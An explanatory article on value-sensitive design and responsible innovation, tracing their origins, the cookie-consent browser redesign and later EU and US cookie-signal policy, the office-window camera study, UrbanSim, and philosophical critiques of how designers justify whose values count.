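# Value-sensitive design and responsible innovation: how they are carried out and where they fall short in practice

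## What value-sensitive design and responsible innovation are

Value-sensitive design (VSD) is a method for designing technology that both works properly and serves human values such as privacy or fairness. Batya Friedman, then a computer scientist at Colby College, began it in the 1990s with colleagues in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Responsible innovation is a framework for steering research and development while the work is still going on. It comes from science policy, and its standard statement is a 2013 paper by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten. VSD is mostly for engineers and designers, while responsible innovation is mostly for research funders, universities and project leaders.

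Both are normative frameworks, meaning they give guidance on what people ought to do, so they need reasons as well as facts. In the 2006 chapter *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning invoke the philosophical rule that "is" does not imply "ought". For example, a survey can show that nine in ten users click "accept", but not whether the designer should have asked them in that way.

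### The problem both frameworks answer

A design makes some things easy and others hard, and the difficulties sometimes fall on people who did not choose the design. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an online office calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail, which supports accountability but makes privacy difficult. Video links between offices involve a similar choice, because blurring the picture protects the person at the desk but makes it harder for the group to see who is in and what they are doing. An engineer who picks the resolution is therefore also deciding how much privacy people have, perhaps while thinking only about bandwidth.

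A design can harm people without anyone intending it. Designers of medical records systems, for example, have often had insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses in mind and given too little thought to patients' privacy.

Law and regulation usually come after an innovation. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, traces the delay to how benefits and harms arise. The benefits are generally foreseeable, and particular buyers and sellers enjoy them at once, while the harms tend to be unexpected, delayed and spread thinly across the public. Regulators therefore spend much of their time in "catch-up mode", dealing with products that already have large markets and companies with a stake in keeping them. Research ethics committees do act early, but *Responsible Research and Innovation* (Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe, 2012) points out that they review how scientists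 treat people, animals and genetic material during a study, not what the research is for.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave this problem its best-known form, the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could still change it easily, but they do not know enough about its effects to say what to change or to justify the effort. By the time the effects are plain, control "has become costly and slow". In his example, a British royal commission on motor cars in the first decade of the twentieth century identified the dust they threw up from untarred roads as the most serious problem. Exhaust pollution became obvious only when millions of cars were on the road, and by then whole cities and industries depended on them. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009) lists money already invested,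 infrastructure, institutional commitments, routines and the habits of users as the things that make change difficult in such cases.

Taken literally, the dilemma implies that technology cannot be controlled, but some technologies have been. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to the long decline in fatal air accidents and the large cuts that industrial democracies have made in pollution, including from cars. Control has worked best where a new product does its damage through a familiar mechanism, because "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". A new engine still burns fuel and emits gases that chemists understand. Control has also worked where a few competent organisations run the dangerous equipment and can build in several layers of safety. It has worked less well where the harm depends on how people and institutions respond to an invention, or where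 the technology is too diffuse to define. Much of what VSD and responsible innovation deal with is of this harder kind. For example, how much the shared calendar reduces privacy depends on what managers do with it.

Collingridge advised societies to keep several options open, to prefer technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to fix, and to be wary of very large, capital-intensive installations, rather than rely on better forecasting. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his argument. This neglect matters because early ethical judgement is unreliable for the same reason as early risk assessment. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) describes an ethical version of the dilemma, in which ethics comes either too soon, when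 it is too speculative to rely on, or too late to change much. A framework that asks people to look ahead should therefore also give them a way to correct their mistakes. Friedman and colleagues offer one. They warn designers that unforeseen values and conflicts often emerge after release, and recommend software flexible enough to accommodate them.

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) objects that Collingridge identified a problem of timing without explaining what causes it. It argues that no single agent has access to all the knowledge needed to act on a moral concern. If that is right, a design team can reduce its early ignorance by asking the people who have the missing knowledge, as well as by waiting. Both frameworks call for this kind of consultation.

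### Value-sensitive design

Friedman's early work was about bias. In 1997 she edited a volume whose first chapter, which she wrote with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They sorted bias by whether it came from attitudes that existed before the system, technical constraints, or use in circumstances the designers had not planned for. The publisher, CSLI Publications, presented the book as a case for making value-sensitive design part of the culture of computer science.

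Participatory Design, among other earlier approaches, had already brought democratic values into the design of workplace systems. Value-sensitive design (VSD) covered every kind of value, and it extended beyond the workplace to schools, homes, commerce and public life.

Friedman and colleagues define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Their examples include morning tea, friendship and clean air. Value-sensitive design emphasizes moral values, meaning those that bear on fairness, justice, human welfare and virtue, and distinguishes them from usability. To illustrate the distinction, they borrow a hypothetical case from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, in which a system catches benefit fraud by asking unemployed applicants many personal questions and checking the answers for inconsistencies. Such a system could be pleasant to use and still be morally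 objectionable.

A stakeholder is any person, group or organisation that a technology affects. Direct stakeholders interact with the system or its output. Indirect stakeholders are affected without using it, as patients are by a records system that only staff can open. The distinction does not depend on rank, and one person can be both. An urban planner who runs a simulation of a city's growth is a direct stakeholder, and also an indirect one if they live in that city.

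Value-sensitive design rests on the claim that designers influence which values a technology supports but do not fully determine them. Friedman and colleagues reject both the idea that values are simply inscribed in a technology and the idea that they come entirely from society. They give the example of a screwdriver, which is good for turning screws and can also pry things open or dig up weeds, but works poorly as a ladle. Designers therefore bear some responsibility for the outcome, but they cannot learn everything they need to know from the design alone.

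Value-sensitive design consists of three kinds of investigation, which a team repeats and combines as the design develops. In conceptual investigations, the team identifies the stakeholders and the values at stake, and works out what each value means. In empirical investigations, it studies the people concerned through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. In technical investigations, it examines how existing technology helps or hinders a value, or builds something that serves the value better.

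The 2006 chapter applied this to web-browser cookies, video "windows" for windowless offices, and a simulation of urban growth. In 2019, Friedman and David Hendry gathered the theory and seventeen methods into a book, *Value Sensitive Design*. Its second edition, published in 2026, has twenty-two methods and a set of practical exercises. The exercises would suit the many engineers who, as Friedman described them in a podcast, protest "I'm not a moral philosopher" and ask how they are supposed to know right from wrong (University of Washington Tech Policy Lab, *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators*, 2026). The Value Sensitive Design Lab, the research group behind the method, commits itself to "progress (not perfection)" in *About VSD*. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* calls VSD probably the most widespread and most developed method for bringing ethical values into design.

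### Responsible innovation

Responsible innovation has a longer and more complicated history. One source is technology assessment, which began as a technocratic exercise in which experts studied a technology's likely effects to advise governments. A later variant, constructive technology assessment, brought in more participants and a wider range of issues, usually aiming to do so before commitments became irreversible. Another source is the research on ethical, legal and social implications that developed alongside the Human Genome Project from the end of the 1980s.

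Public engagement was a third influence, especially in Britain. After a run of controversies over science and technology, a House of Lords committee acknowledged in 2000 that citizens distrusted scientific institutions, and policymakers began to look for ways to consult the public earlier. The results disappointed some who studied them. Stilgoe later wrote in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* that public debates about emerging technologies had typically been "disconnected from any policy or scientific response".

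Much of the vocabulary of responsible innovation came from nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. The United States' National Nanotechnology Initiative adopted the phrase "responsible development" in 2004. Two years later, the country's National Research Council described it as balancing efforts to maximise the technology's contributions and minimise its bad consequences, while making every reasonable effort to anticipate unintended ones.

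The European Commission embraced the idea in 2011, before it had a clear definition. Owen and colleagues report that a senior official, Octavi Quintana, opened a workshop in Brussels that May by saying, "We need your help to define responsible research and innovation." A week later, at a meeting in the French Embassy in London, René von Schomberg of the Commission circulated a paper with a working definition. It described responsible research and innovation (RRI), which became the name of the Commission's policy programme, as "a transparent, interactive process by which societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive". They respond to each other on whether the innovation process and its marketable products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable for society. The aim is for scientific and technological advances to find a proper place in society.

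*Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) defines responsible innovation as "taking care of the future", which people do by acting together as stewards of science and innovation today. The paper came partly out of the researchers' work with a British geoengineering project.

Von Schomberg's definition describes a process and the tests that its marketable products should pass. He drew those tests from goals already in the European Union's treaties, including economic growth, jobs, competitiveness, environmental quality and sustainable development, rather than trying to define the good life. This gives officials something definite to work with, though Owen and colleagues point out that some of these goals conflict directly. Stilgoe and colleagues instead describe a duty to care for the future. Their definition includes neither markets nor a list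 of approved goals, so the people involved have to argue about what that care requires. It suits research whose products nobody can yet describe, but on its own it would give a laboratory very little practical guidance.

The responsible innovation framework has four dimensions. Anticipation means asking "what if" about intended and unintended effects, without claiming to predict them. Reflexivity means that researchers and institutions examine their own assumptions, commitments and motives. Inclusion means bringing the public and other outside voices into the discussion early enough to affect decisions. Responsiveness is the capacity to change a project's shape or direction in response to what the other three reveal.

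The term "responsible innovation" deserves some wariness because hardly anybody argues for irresponsible innovation, which makes the phrase easy to endorse. Owen and colleagues asked at the outset whether it might be a new label for old ideas, useful mainly for easing through policies that governments had already chosen. Six years later, Genus and Stirling still saw a danger that institutions would use it to decide how to carry out a favoured plan and give less thought to which plan to follow.

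### How the two fit together

VSD focuses mainly on an artefact and the people designing it. It can start from a value, a context of use or a technology, including one that somebody else has already decided to build. Responsible innovation focuses on projects, funders and institutions, and it raises questions that come before any design, about why to do the project at all and who will benefit. A software team could take up VSD largely on its own initiative, whereas much of responsible innovation needs the cooperation of whoever controls the money or the research agenda.

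VSD and responsible innovation overlap. Friedman and colleagues also ask about incentives and reward structures inside organisations, and they acknowledge that moral values may conflict with commercial interests and power. In such conflicts, VSD can contribute a better alternative. They imagine a standards committee about to adopt a protocol that threatens privacy. If a VSD team can produce another protocol that does the same job with less intrusion, citizens, advocacy groups and the committee's own staff can rebut the claim that there was no other reasonable choice. The committee could still ignore them. Responsible innovation deals more with institutions, but according to Genus and Stirling it too makes little explicit provision for differences of power, and its advocates have dealt mostly with scientists, funders, policymakers and firms, and less with citizens.

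The frameworks are compatible, and their advocates have treated them that way. Stilgoe and colleagues list value-sensitive design among the techniques for responsiveness, along with moratoriums and stage gates (review points that a project must pass before it continues). By 2012 a Dutch research programme on responsible innovation was using value-sensitive design in its projects. Interest has also come from the field of technology assessment. In a review of *Value sensitive design*, Vetter (2021) welcomed the attention that the method's theory gives to unintended as well as intended effects.

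Value-sensitive design (VSD) and responsible innovation are useful together. A public consultation may reveal that people fear constant monitoring by a new device, and VSD has methods for turning that fear into a different sensor, a different default setting or a shorter period of data storage. Sometimes VSD investigations find an objection that no redesign can meet, and then the team needs a funder or manager who is willing to stop the project.

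## The three investigations, followed through one project

Around 2000, in one of the first complete trials of VSD, Friedman, Daniel Howe and the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten rebuilt part of a web browser so that people could give informed consent to cookies. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser and the browser sends back on later visits. Websites use cookies to keep people logged in and to remember what is in a shopping basket. A third-party cookie comes from another company, often an advertiser whose material appears on the page, and lets that company recognise the same browser on many sites.

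Friedman and colleagues cite a 2000 report by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which found that 59% of websites that collected identifying information neither told visitors they were doing so nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll the same year, however, 88% of users wanted sites to ask for consent.

### Conceptual investigation: what consent requires

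In a conceptual investigation, the team works mostly from written material, such as philosophy, law and earlier research. The cookie team chose informed consent as its central value. It then used research ethics, including the Belmont Report, the American guidelines for protecting people in experiments, to develop criteria for judging a browser. "Informed" covers disclosure and comprehension, and "consent" covers voluntariness, competence and agreement.

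Disclosure means giving people accurate information about the benefits and harms they might reasonably expect. In *Cookies, Web Browsers, and Informed Consent Online* (2001), a University of Washington lecture on the project, the team listed what this includes: what the site will collect, who will have access to it, how long they will keep it, what they will use it for and how they will protect the person's identity. A browser that reports only that a site wants to store a cookie discloses almost none of this.

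Comprehension means the person interprets the information correctly, so a browser has to use words that ordinary people understand. Everyday Ethics' *Model for Informed Consent Online* lists the model's design principles, which include avoiding jargon and describing choices by their effects. A question about letting an advertiser recognise you on other sites is easier to answer than one about third-party cookies.

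Voluntariness means that nobody forces the choice. The team also counted it as coercion when there is only one reasonable way to get a service that a person needs. A browser can offer a "decline" button, but it cannot make a website work properly for people who press it. Competence, the mental, emotional and physical capacity to consent, is also largely beyond a browser's control, because the browser cannot tell whether a child is at the keyboard. Agreement means a reasonably clear and ongoing opportunity to accept or decline, so a browser needs to let people change their minds later.

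Such definitions affect what a team builds. Friedman and colleagues give trust as an example. One influential American report defined a trustworthy system as one that performs correctly, securely and as expected. Friedman's group defined trust as a relationship in which people are vulnerable to others and believe those others will not harm them. A team using the first definition would concentrate on reliability and might never ask whether the company running the system means its users well.

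### Technical investigation: judging the browsers that existed

The cookie team began its technical work by studying existing products. In *Cookies and web browser design* (2001), Millett, Friedman and Felten judged successive versions of the two leading browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, against their criteria for consent. They examined the browsers' menus, dialog boxes and settings over five years, beginning in 1995. The University of Washington lecture extended the history to early 2001.

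| Date | Browser | What users could do | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1995 | Netscape 1.1 | Nothing: cookies were invisible and had no settings | Accept all |
| Summer 1996 | Netscape 3.0, Internet Explorer 3.0 | Decline cookies one at a time | Accept all |
| Summer 1997 | Netscape 4.0, Internet Explorer 4.0 | Turn cookies off; in Netscape, accept only some classes | Accept all |
| Spring 1999 | Netscape 4.6, Internet Explorer 5.0 | In Internet Explorer too, accept only some classes | Accept all |
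| Winter 2001 | Netscape 6.01 | View a cookie's contents, delete it, block particular sites | Accept all |

The team credited the industry with a sustained effort, and users did gain options over these years, but the default never changed. A person who installed a browser in 1999 and left the settings alone accepted every cookie and saw no sign of it, just as they would have in 1995.

Millett and colleagues identified six remaining problems and proposed remedies. Browsers disclosed some facts about a cookie but not its purpose, benefits or risks, so the team suggested adding a field for each. Users had to go through at least three levels of menus to change the default, so the team wanted the setting near the top under a heading such as "Privacy and Security". Internet Explorer made people refuse third-party cookies one at a time, when a single option would do. Browsers gave users no control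 over how long a cookie lasted, although Netscape 6.01 later let them delete cookies.

The last two problems were harder. The team wanted a default that protected consent without asking people too many questions, and thought that novices and experts would probably need different defaults. It also noted that browsers could warn users when a site stored a cookie but not when the site later used it. The lecture listed three question marks as the remedy for this problem.

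The University of Washington team also concluded from the review that a browser could not solve the whole problem, because some remedies required changes beyond its reach and were difficult or no longer possible. A browser can add a box for a cookie's purpose, for example, but only the website can fill it in truthfully. More generally, the team concluded that designing for a value from the start is much easier than adding it to an existing system.

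### Technical investigation: building a better browser

The team then used its criteria and list of problems to redesign Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape, whose code anyone could modify. It added a display that made people aware of cookies while they browsed, and it provided information about cookies and controls for managing them at the moment they became relevant.

The display was a sidebar on the left of the browser window. Each time a site set a cookie, a coloured entry appeared there, red for third-party cookies and green for all others. People could ignore the list and carry on reading. Clicking an entry opened a window where they could read about that cookie and manage it.

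The design addresses several components of consent. The sidebar discloses what earlier browsers hid, and the colours make the most intrusive kind of cookie easy to notice without technical knowledge. The controls open from the entry itself, so people can refuse without searching three levels of menus. People also learn about cookies by seeing them arrive, which Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, call "informing through interaction".

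### Empirical investigation: watching people use it

In an empirical investigation, the team may study how people understand a value, how they rank it against convenience, or whether they do what they say. The cookie team ran formative evaluations, which are tests used to improve an unfinished design.

Early versions of the redesign supported informed consent at the expense of usability. The team concluded that its five criteria were incomplete and added a sixth, minimal distraction, which requires a design to meet the other five without unduly diverting people from their task. The team reasoned that people who face constant requests about trivial matters may become numb to them and pay too little attention when an important one arrives, and that people will accept or decline by rote if the whole process becomes an intolerable nuisance. Too much distraction can therefore defeat informed consent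 even when a design meets the other five criteria.

Friedman and colleagues say that the evaluations shaped the design and then validated it, but their account doesn't report the number of participants or how much better people understood cookies. They present the project as a proof of concept. It is good evidence that the three investigations can correct one another, but much weaker evidence that the sidebar would have worked for the general public.

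### Telling the investigations apart, and putting them in order

Technical and empirical investigations can look alike, since both may involve collecting data about a working product. Friedman and colleagues separate them by what the team is studying. Counting the menus between a user and the cookie setting is technical because it examines the browser, while watching whether people find the setting is empirical because it examines the users. A team that confuses the two may confirm that a notice is on the screen and wrongly conclude that people know what it says.

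*Three Modes of Investigation*, a teaching guide to VSD from Northeastern University, includes testing prototypes with stakeholders in the technical investigation rather than the empirical one. This is a sensible way to plan the work, since the same people often build and test. But the distinction matters when a team reports its results, because a finding about software needs different evidence from a finding about people's understanding.

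The same technique can also serve different kinds of investigation. Friedman, Hendry and Borning describe value scenarios, which are short stories about life with a technology. In a conceptual investigation of phones that let parents monitor teenagers, researchers wrote some twenty scenarios to explore possible conflicts. In an empirical investigation for another project, homeless young people, service providers and police officers wrote their own stories about how a phone might keep a young person safe, and the researchers studied what they wrote.

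A team can largely choose the order of the investigations. The cookie project started from a value, while UrbanSim, the simulation of urban growth, started from a technology and a context of use. The guide from Northeastern University puts empirical work first, on the ground that designers cannot build values into a technology without knowing who its users are and what they care about. Friedman, Hendry and Borning see "no a priori constraints" on when a team may use most methods. They also warn that people often cannot reflect directly on a concept they use, so asking "What is privacy?" may produce little. There is therefore a practical case for doing some conceptual work to define the topic before interviewing people, and then asking them about a concrete situation.

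Repeating the three investigations matters more than the order in which they are done. If the cookie team had stopped after its conceptual work, it might have built a browser that halted at every cookie to explain the cookie's purpose, benefits and risks in plain words, with equal buttons for yes and no. That design would have done well on disclosure and agreement, but many users would soon have been clicking without reading. The team could discover this only by testing a design on people, and the discovery was useful only because the team was willing to revise its definition of good consent.

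### What became of the idea

The team released its tools as a Mozilla plug-in, an optional addition to the browser. This limited their reach because a plug-in helps only those who install it, and most people keep the default settings, as the team's own history of browsers shows.

The model of consent has outlasted the software. Friedman and colleagues used it to examine the advertisements that Gmail originally placed beside people's messages, and to draft a privacy licence for a location-tracking application. *Meaningful digital consent* (2025), a VSD study in the context of Canadian privacy law, still uses all six criteria and adds the values of honesty, helpfulness, universal usability and privacy.

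In Europe, the law requires consent for many cookies, and each website usually asks for it with its own banner. The job of asking has thus moved from the user's browser to the websites, many of which profit when users agree. The resulting "cookie fatigue" closely resembles the numbness that the Mozilla team described.

Even a fairly good banner has this problem. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the press release announcing EU governments' latest position on cookie rules, opens with one. The banner explains that optional cookies produce anonymous statistics. It has one button for accepting all cookies and another for accepting only the necessary ones, so refusing takes no more effort than accepting. But it mentions no risks, and it still interrupts someone who came to read the press release.

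In *Okay, whatever*, Habib, Li and colleagues (2022) inspected 191 consent interfaces for designs that might steer or confuse people. They then showed each of 1,109 participants one of twelve banner versions during a shopping task on a mock website. The best version overall blocked the page until people chose, displayed the options directly, and left a permanent button for changing the decision. The button provides the ongoing agreement that the Mozilla team wanted. But blocking the page is the opposite of the quiet sidebar, which suggests that it is hard for a single website to get a considered answer without interrupting people.

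*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a field experiment that randomly varied the cookie banners people saw. Without any manipulation in the design, users accepted all cookies more than half the time. When some options took extra clicks to reach, people shifted strongly towards the easier ones. This supports the old complaint about settings three menus deep. It also means that an acceptance rate, high or low, is not good evidence on its own of what people want.

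### Moving the choice back into the browser

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed something closer to the original idea. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would let people set their cookie preferences centrally in the browser, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. A new Article 88b of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, would require websites to accept an automatic signal carrying that choice. Euronews (2026) describes a one-click system in which, under the proposal, a site would have to wait six months before asking again. It also reports objections that the system would create new gatekeepers and raise European firms' advertising costs.

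Business groups also objected on legal grounds. In a joint position published by the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan (2026), they argued that consent must be specific and informed, which a uniform setting made in advance cannot be. They thought people could use such a signal to refuse consent across all sites, but that giving valid consent this way would be difficult, so they wanted the article removed.

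The Mozilla team's model supports half of this argument. Agreeing requires disclosure and comprehension, and nobody can understand the purposes of a site they have not yet visited. Refusing requires much less, because a person who declines everything does not need to know the details of each request. The objection is therefore a reason to limit the signal to refusals, but gives little support for having no signal at all. Friedman, Hendry and Borning similarly recommend that when a protocol releases information, people should be able to turn the release off and be confident that it is off.

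The Council, which represents the member states, removed the article from its draft on 18 June 2026. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* attributes the change to intense industry lobbying, with Google playing a central role. Max Schrems of the campaign group noyb accused the tracking industry of being "terrified of consumers being able to simply say 'no'". In September, noyb's *Open Letter* from a coalition of 19 organisations, businesses and academics urged the EU to abolish the banner.

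On 21 October, the Council agreed a position that would reduce the number of banners without requiring a browser setting (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). A site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Cookies that measure advertising matched to the page, or limit how often a person sees an advertisement, would need no consent. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes the aim as fewer banners, "but not too few". Exempting minor uses fits the consent model, whose design principles begin with deciding whether something needs consent. But people would still have to answer site by site for everything else.

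The browser signal has done better in the United States, where several states have adopted Global Privacy Control, a setting that automatically sends websites an opt-out. At least 385,000 websites have implemented it, according to *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Firefox already supports the setting, and a California law signed in October 2025 requires all major browsers to include an opt-out signal by 1 January 2027, according to iubenda's *Browser-level consent signals*. The signal conveys only a refusal, so it avoids the difficulty of obtaining specific, informed agreement.

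A good design was therefore available for more than twenty years before lawmakers began to require anything like it. The Mozilla team could show that a browser could better support informed consent, but it couldn't control browser makers' defaults or make websites state their purposes honestly. The American signal has spread with the backing of state laws, while the European one has stalled because lawmakers haven't agreed on it. The European Parliament could still restore it. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's negotiators are working through more than 1,500 amendments and expect to have a position in February 2027, after which talks with the Council can begin.

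## Choosing whose values count, and justifying the choice

The cookie project's team had chosen to focus on informed consent before it studied anyone, and the people it wanted to help were plainly the browser's users. A team building a hospital system or a traffic model has a harder start because it has to decide which groups to consider and which of their concerns to build for, and it may have to defend those decisions to people it left out.

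### Making the lists

In their 2006 chapter, Friedman and colleagues break this work into steps. The team first lists direct and indirect stakeholders by role, so a hospital list might include nurses, patients and visiting relatives. The list is awkward for teams that use personas, which are short portraits of imaginary users written to make a group vivid, because one person can fill several roles but a persona normally stands for one group. Friedman and colleagues let a persona belong to several groups, and they warn that personas tend to become stereotypes.

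With a little imagination, everyone could be counted as an indirect stakeholder. The chapter's rule of thumb is to give priority to people whom the technology affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. Children and others who cannot easily speak for themselves need representatives or, failing that, advocates. In their later survey of methods, Friedman and colleagues also want the team to explain why it included some groups and left out others. Outsiders can then dispute those reasons.

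For each group, the team writes down the likely benefits and harms and names the value behind each one. The value is obvious for "invasion of privacy", but a better mood at work might involve psychological welfare, creativity, productivity or health. Interviews help identify the value, and Friedman and colleagues recommend asking "Why?" more than once. They imagine an older person who dislikes a video system that lets relatives look in. Asked why, the person says the relatives can know that somebody is visiting, but not who it is. This reveals a conflict between the relatives' wish for reassurance and the person's wish for control. Asked why again, the person says a new friend is none of the family's business, which shows what privacy means to this person.

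The team also distinguishes three sets of values, which the Value Sensitive Design Lab treats as part of the method's theory. Designer values are what the people building the system care about. Explicitly supported values are those the team openly commits the system to serving. Stakeholder values are what the various groups care about, whether or not the team agrees with them. A programmer who cycles to work, for example, may want a city with fewer cars, and it is better to admit this preference than to let it influence the code without acknowledgment.

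Finally, the team writes a working definition of each important value. The 2006 chapter defines privacy as a person's claim or right to determine what information about them reaches other people. On that definition, someone in a public square still has privacy to lose, because they have not agreed to appear on a screen elsewhere, even though people nearby can see them. A team that defined privacy as being out of sight would find no privacy issue to investigate in the square.

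### The office window

Researchers at the University of Washington faced this situation. They covered an office window with a 50-inch screen that showed live, high-definition video of the plaza and fountain outside. Earlier studies had found that views of nature reduce stress and help hospital patients recover, and the team wanted to know whether nature on a screen could do the same for people in offices without windows.

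The office workers were the direct stakeholders. The team compared the screen with the real window and with a blank wall, and measured heart rate, eye movements and performance on mental tasks. In the early results, people looked at the screen as often as at the real window, but the window calmed them more after mild stress. Peter Kahn and colleagues published the finished experiment in 2008 and found that the screen helped people recover no better than the blank wall did.

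The researchers then asked who else the installation affected. In *The Watcher and the Watched*, Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) concede that it could be nearly everyone, including future generations. But one group stood out, the people who crossed the plaza on ordinary business and now appeared recognisably on a stranger's wall.

The team surveyed 750 people at a card table in the plaza, using a form that described the camera. They first asked people how they felt, offering twelve words or phrases to circle, four positive, four neutral and four negative. They mentioned privacy only after that, so that the word itself would not cause the worry. People who thought the display violated their privacy then answered questions about remedies, including a law restricting such displays and a large sign announcing the camera. In a second study, the researchers interviewed 120 people, 30 in the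 plaza and the rest inside the office.

In the University of Washington's *When it comes to privacy gender matters* (2006), 55% of those surveyed had some concern about a camera collecting their image in a public place and displaying it elsewhere. Their reasons went beyond privacy in the narrow sense to physical safety, psychological wellbeing and consent. More women than men objected, whether the pictures went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and whether one person or millions would see them. Women watching the display in the office were as concerned as women being filmed in the plaza, but men in the plaza were more concerned than men in the office. A team that had tested the display only on its users would therefore have underestimated how much men mind being filmed.

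The researchers also looked for earlier work on the gender difference. Among 1,574 papers on human-computer interaction published from 2000 to 2004, they found 32 with empirical findings on privacy, and none of the 32 included an analysis of gender.

The survey's respondents were people willing to stop at a table on one American campus, and 56% of them were between 18 and 25. A follow-up in Stockholm found a similar pattern, but it too was done at a university in a rich country. The study is convincing evidence that many passers-by care about such a camera, but it doesn't reliably show what share of the public does. It also let people in the plaza comment on the camera but gave them no control over it.

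### UrbanSim

The UrbanSim team could not narrow its work to one or two values. Its simulation forecasts how a city might grow over twenty years or more if, for example, the city builds a rail line or limits development at its edge. People who argue about such plans want very different things. Friedman and colleagues mention affordable housing, open space, room for business to expand, freight mobility, short commutes, property rights and minimal government intervention, among others.

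The team committed to three values. Fairness meant the simulation should not discriminate against any group or favour one form of transport or one policy. Accountability meant people should be able to check whether it reflected their values and judge how far to trust it. Democracy meant it should help the public to argue and decide. The team deliberately left everything else open so that each group could say what mattered to it and compare the options on that basis.

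This affected both the interface and the underlying model. The web interface offered a large set of indicators, which are measurements drawn from the simulation's results, such as the acres of rural land lost each year, the segregation of poor households, and the split between car and public transport. People chose the indicators that matched their concerns. Simulating walking takes a much finer map than simulating driving, but the team accepted the extra work because leaving walking out would have biased the forecasts towards cars and ignored people who wanted walkable neighbourhoods.

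To support accountability, the team published its code, bug reports and plans. A real traffic light in the laboratory, with a copy on the web, turned red when a new version of the software failed a test. The team also ran the model on the Eugene and Springfield area of Oregon, starting from 1980 data, and compared its forecast for 1994 with what had happened. The predicted and actual employment patterns had a correlation of 0.917, allowing for errors of one cell on a map of 150-metre squares.

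The arrangement is attractive, but a simulation that favours no stakeholder's values offers no judgement on whether a city's preferred plan is unjust. People who want minimal government intervention can look up indicators like anybody else, but the tool exists to help governments plan. The comparison also leaves out concerns that nobody can turn into an indicator. The team still had to decide whose values count, and it did so by publicly defending three values and leaving the rest to other people.

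### What people value and what they ought to value

Noëmi Manders-Huits, a philosopher of technology, thought that VSD had no good way to justify answers of this kind. In *What Values in Design?* (2011) she treated it as the leading candidate for bringing moral values into design, but argued that it had no clear method for identifying stakeholders and did not explain how its empirical and conceptual work fit together. She also found its notion of a value vague and said it lacked an explicit ethical theory for trading one value against another. Her best-known criticism was that VSD risked the naturalistic fallacy when a team used findings about people to decide what to build.

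The naturalistic fallacy, as writers on VSD use the term, is the step from "is" to "ought" that the 2006 chapter warns against. (Philosophers usually call this the is-ought gap and credit it to David Hume. G. E. Moore, who named the fallacy, was attacking attempts to define "good" as a natural property.) It is easy to take this step with the plaza survey, going from the finding that most people there had some concern about the camera to the conclusion that the camera is wrong. That conclusion needs another premise, perhaps that filming people for a display is wrong whenever most of them object. No survey can supply that premise, and others are possible. One might hold that filming is wrong unless each person has agreed, in which case a single objector is enough to make it wrong. Or one might weigh the passers-by's unease against the office workers' gain, which by 2008 looked very small.

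Because 55% were concerned and the screen had hardly any benefit, all three rules lead to the same decision. They would have led to different decisions if 20% had objected and the screen had brought large benefits. In a worse case, residents who want a neighbourhood camera network may sincerely value security and community, but mean by this that certain kinds of people should stay away. A team that only collects and serves stakeholder values has no grounds for refusing what they want.

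Friedman and colleagues anticipated the problem, and their safeguard is the conceptual investigation. It worked in the cookie project because the criteria for consent came from research ethics, not from a poll of users. So the method does not inherently commit the fallacy. But the chapter gives little guidance on which philosophy to consult or what to do when stakeholders' values don't meet its standards, and right after its warning it says that values "depend substantively on the interests and desires of human beings". A hurried team could take that to mean that a survey is enough.

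In a 2018 paper, *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren proposed that users of VSD add a mid-level ethical theory, meaning a set of principles more specific than grand theories such as utilitarianism but more general than judgements about particular cases. According to *Bridging the Theory-Practice Gap*, they reasoned that people who disagree about the highest level of moral theory can often agree on mid-level principles, which are also definite enough to guide action. In medical ethics, for example, a utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept that doctors should respect patients' choices and avoid harming them. The Belmont Report, which the cookie team worked from, contains much the same kind of principles, so that project arguably had the sort of theory Jacobs and Huldtgren proposed.

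Others have filled the gap with the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how people are doing by what they are really able to do and be. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* uses it as a standard for questioning what stakeholders want. It also objects that VSD can hide its practitioners' voices and so give them unearned moral authority. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* draws a procedural approach from Sen's work, which puts more weight on how people reach a decision together than on a fixed account of the good life.

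*Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* reports that Friedman and Hendry declined to adopt any single moral theory because moral discourse is "rife with disagreement". This is a fair reason for a general method to stay uncommitted, since engineers with different moral outlooks can then share its tools, but a poor reason for a particular project to do so. A team that overrides one group's wishes is relying on some principle, whether or not it writes the principle down, and disagreement among philosophers doesn't excuse the team from explaining its decision.

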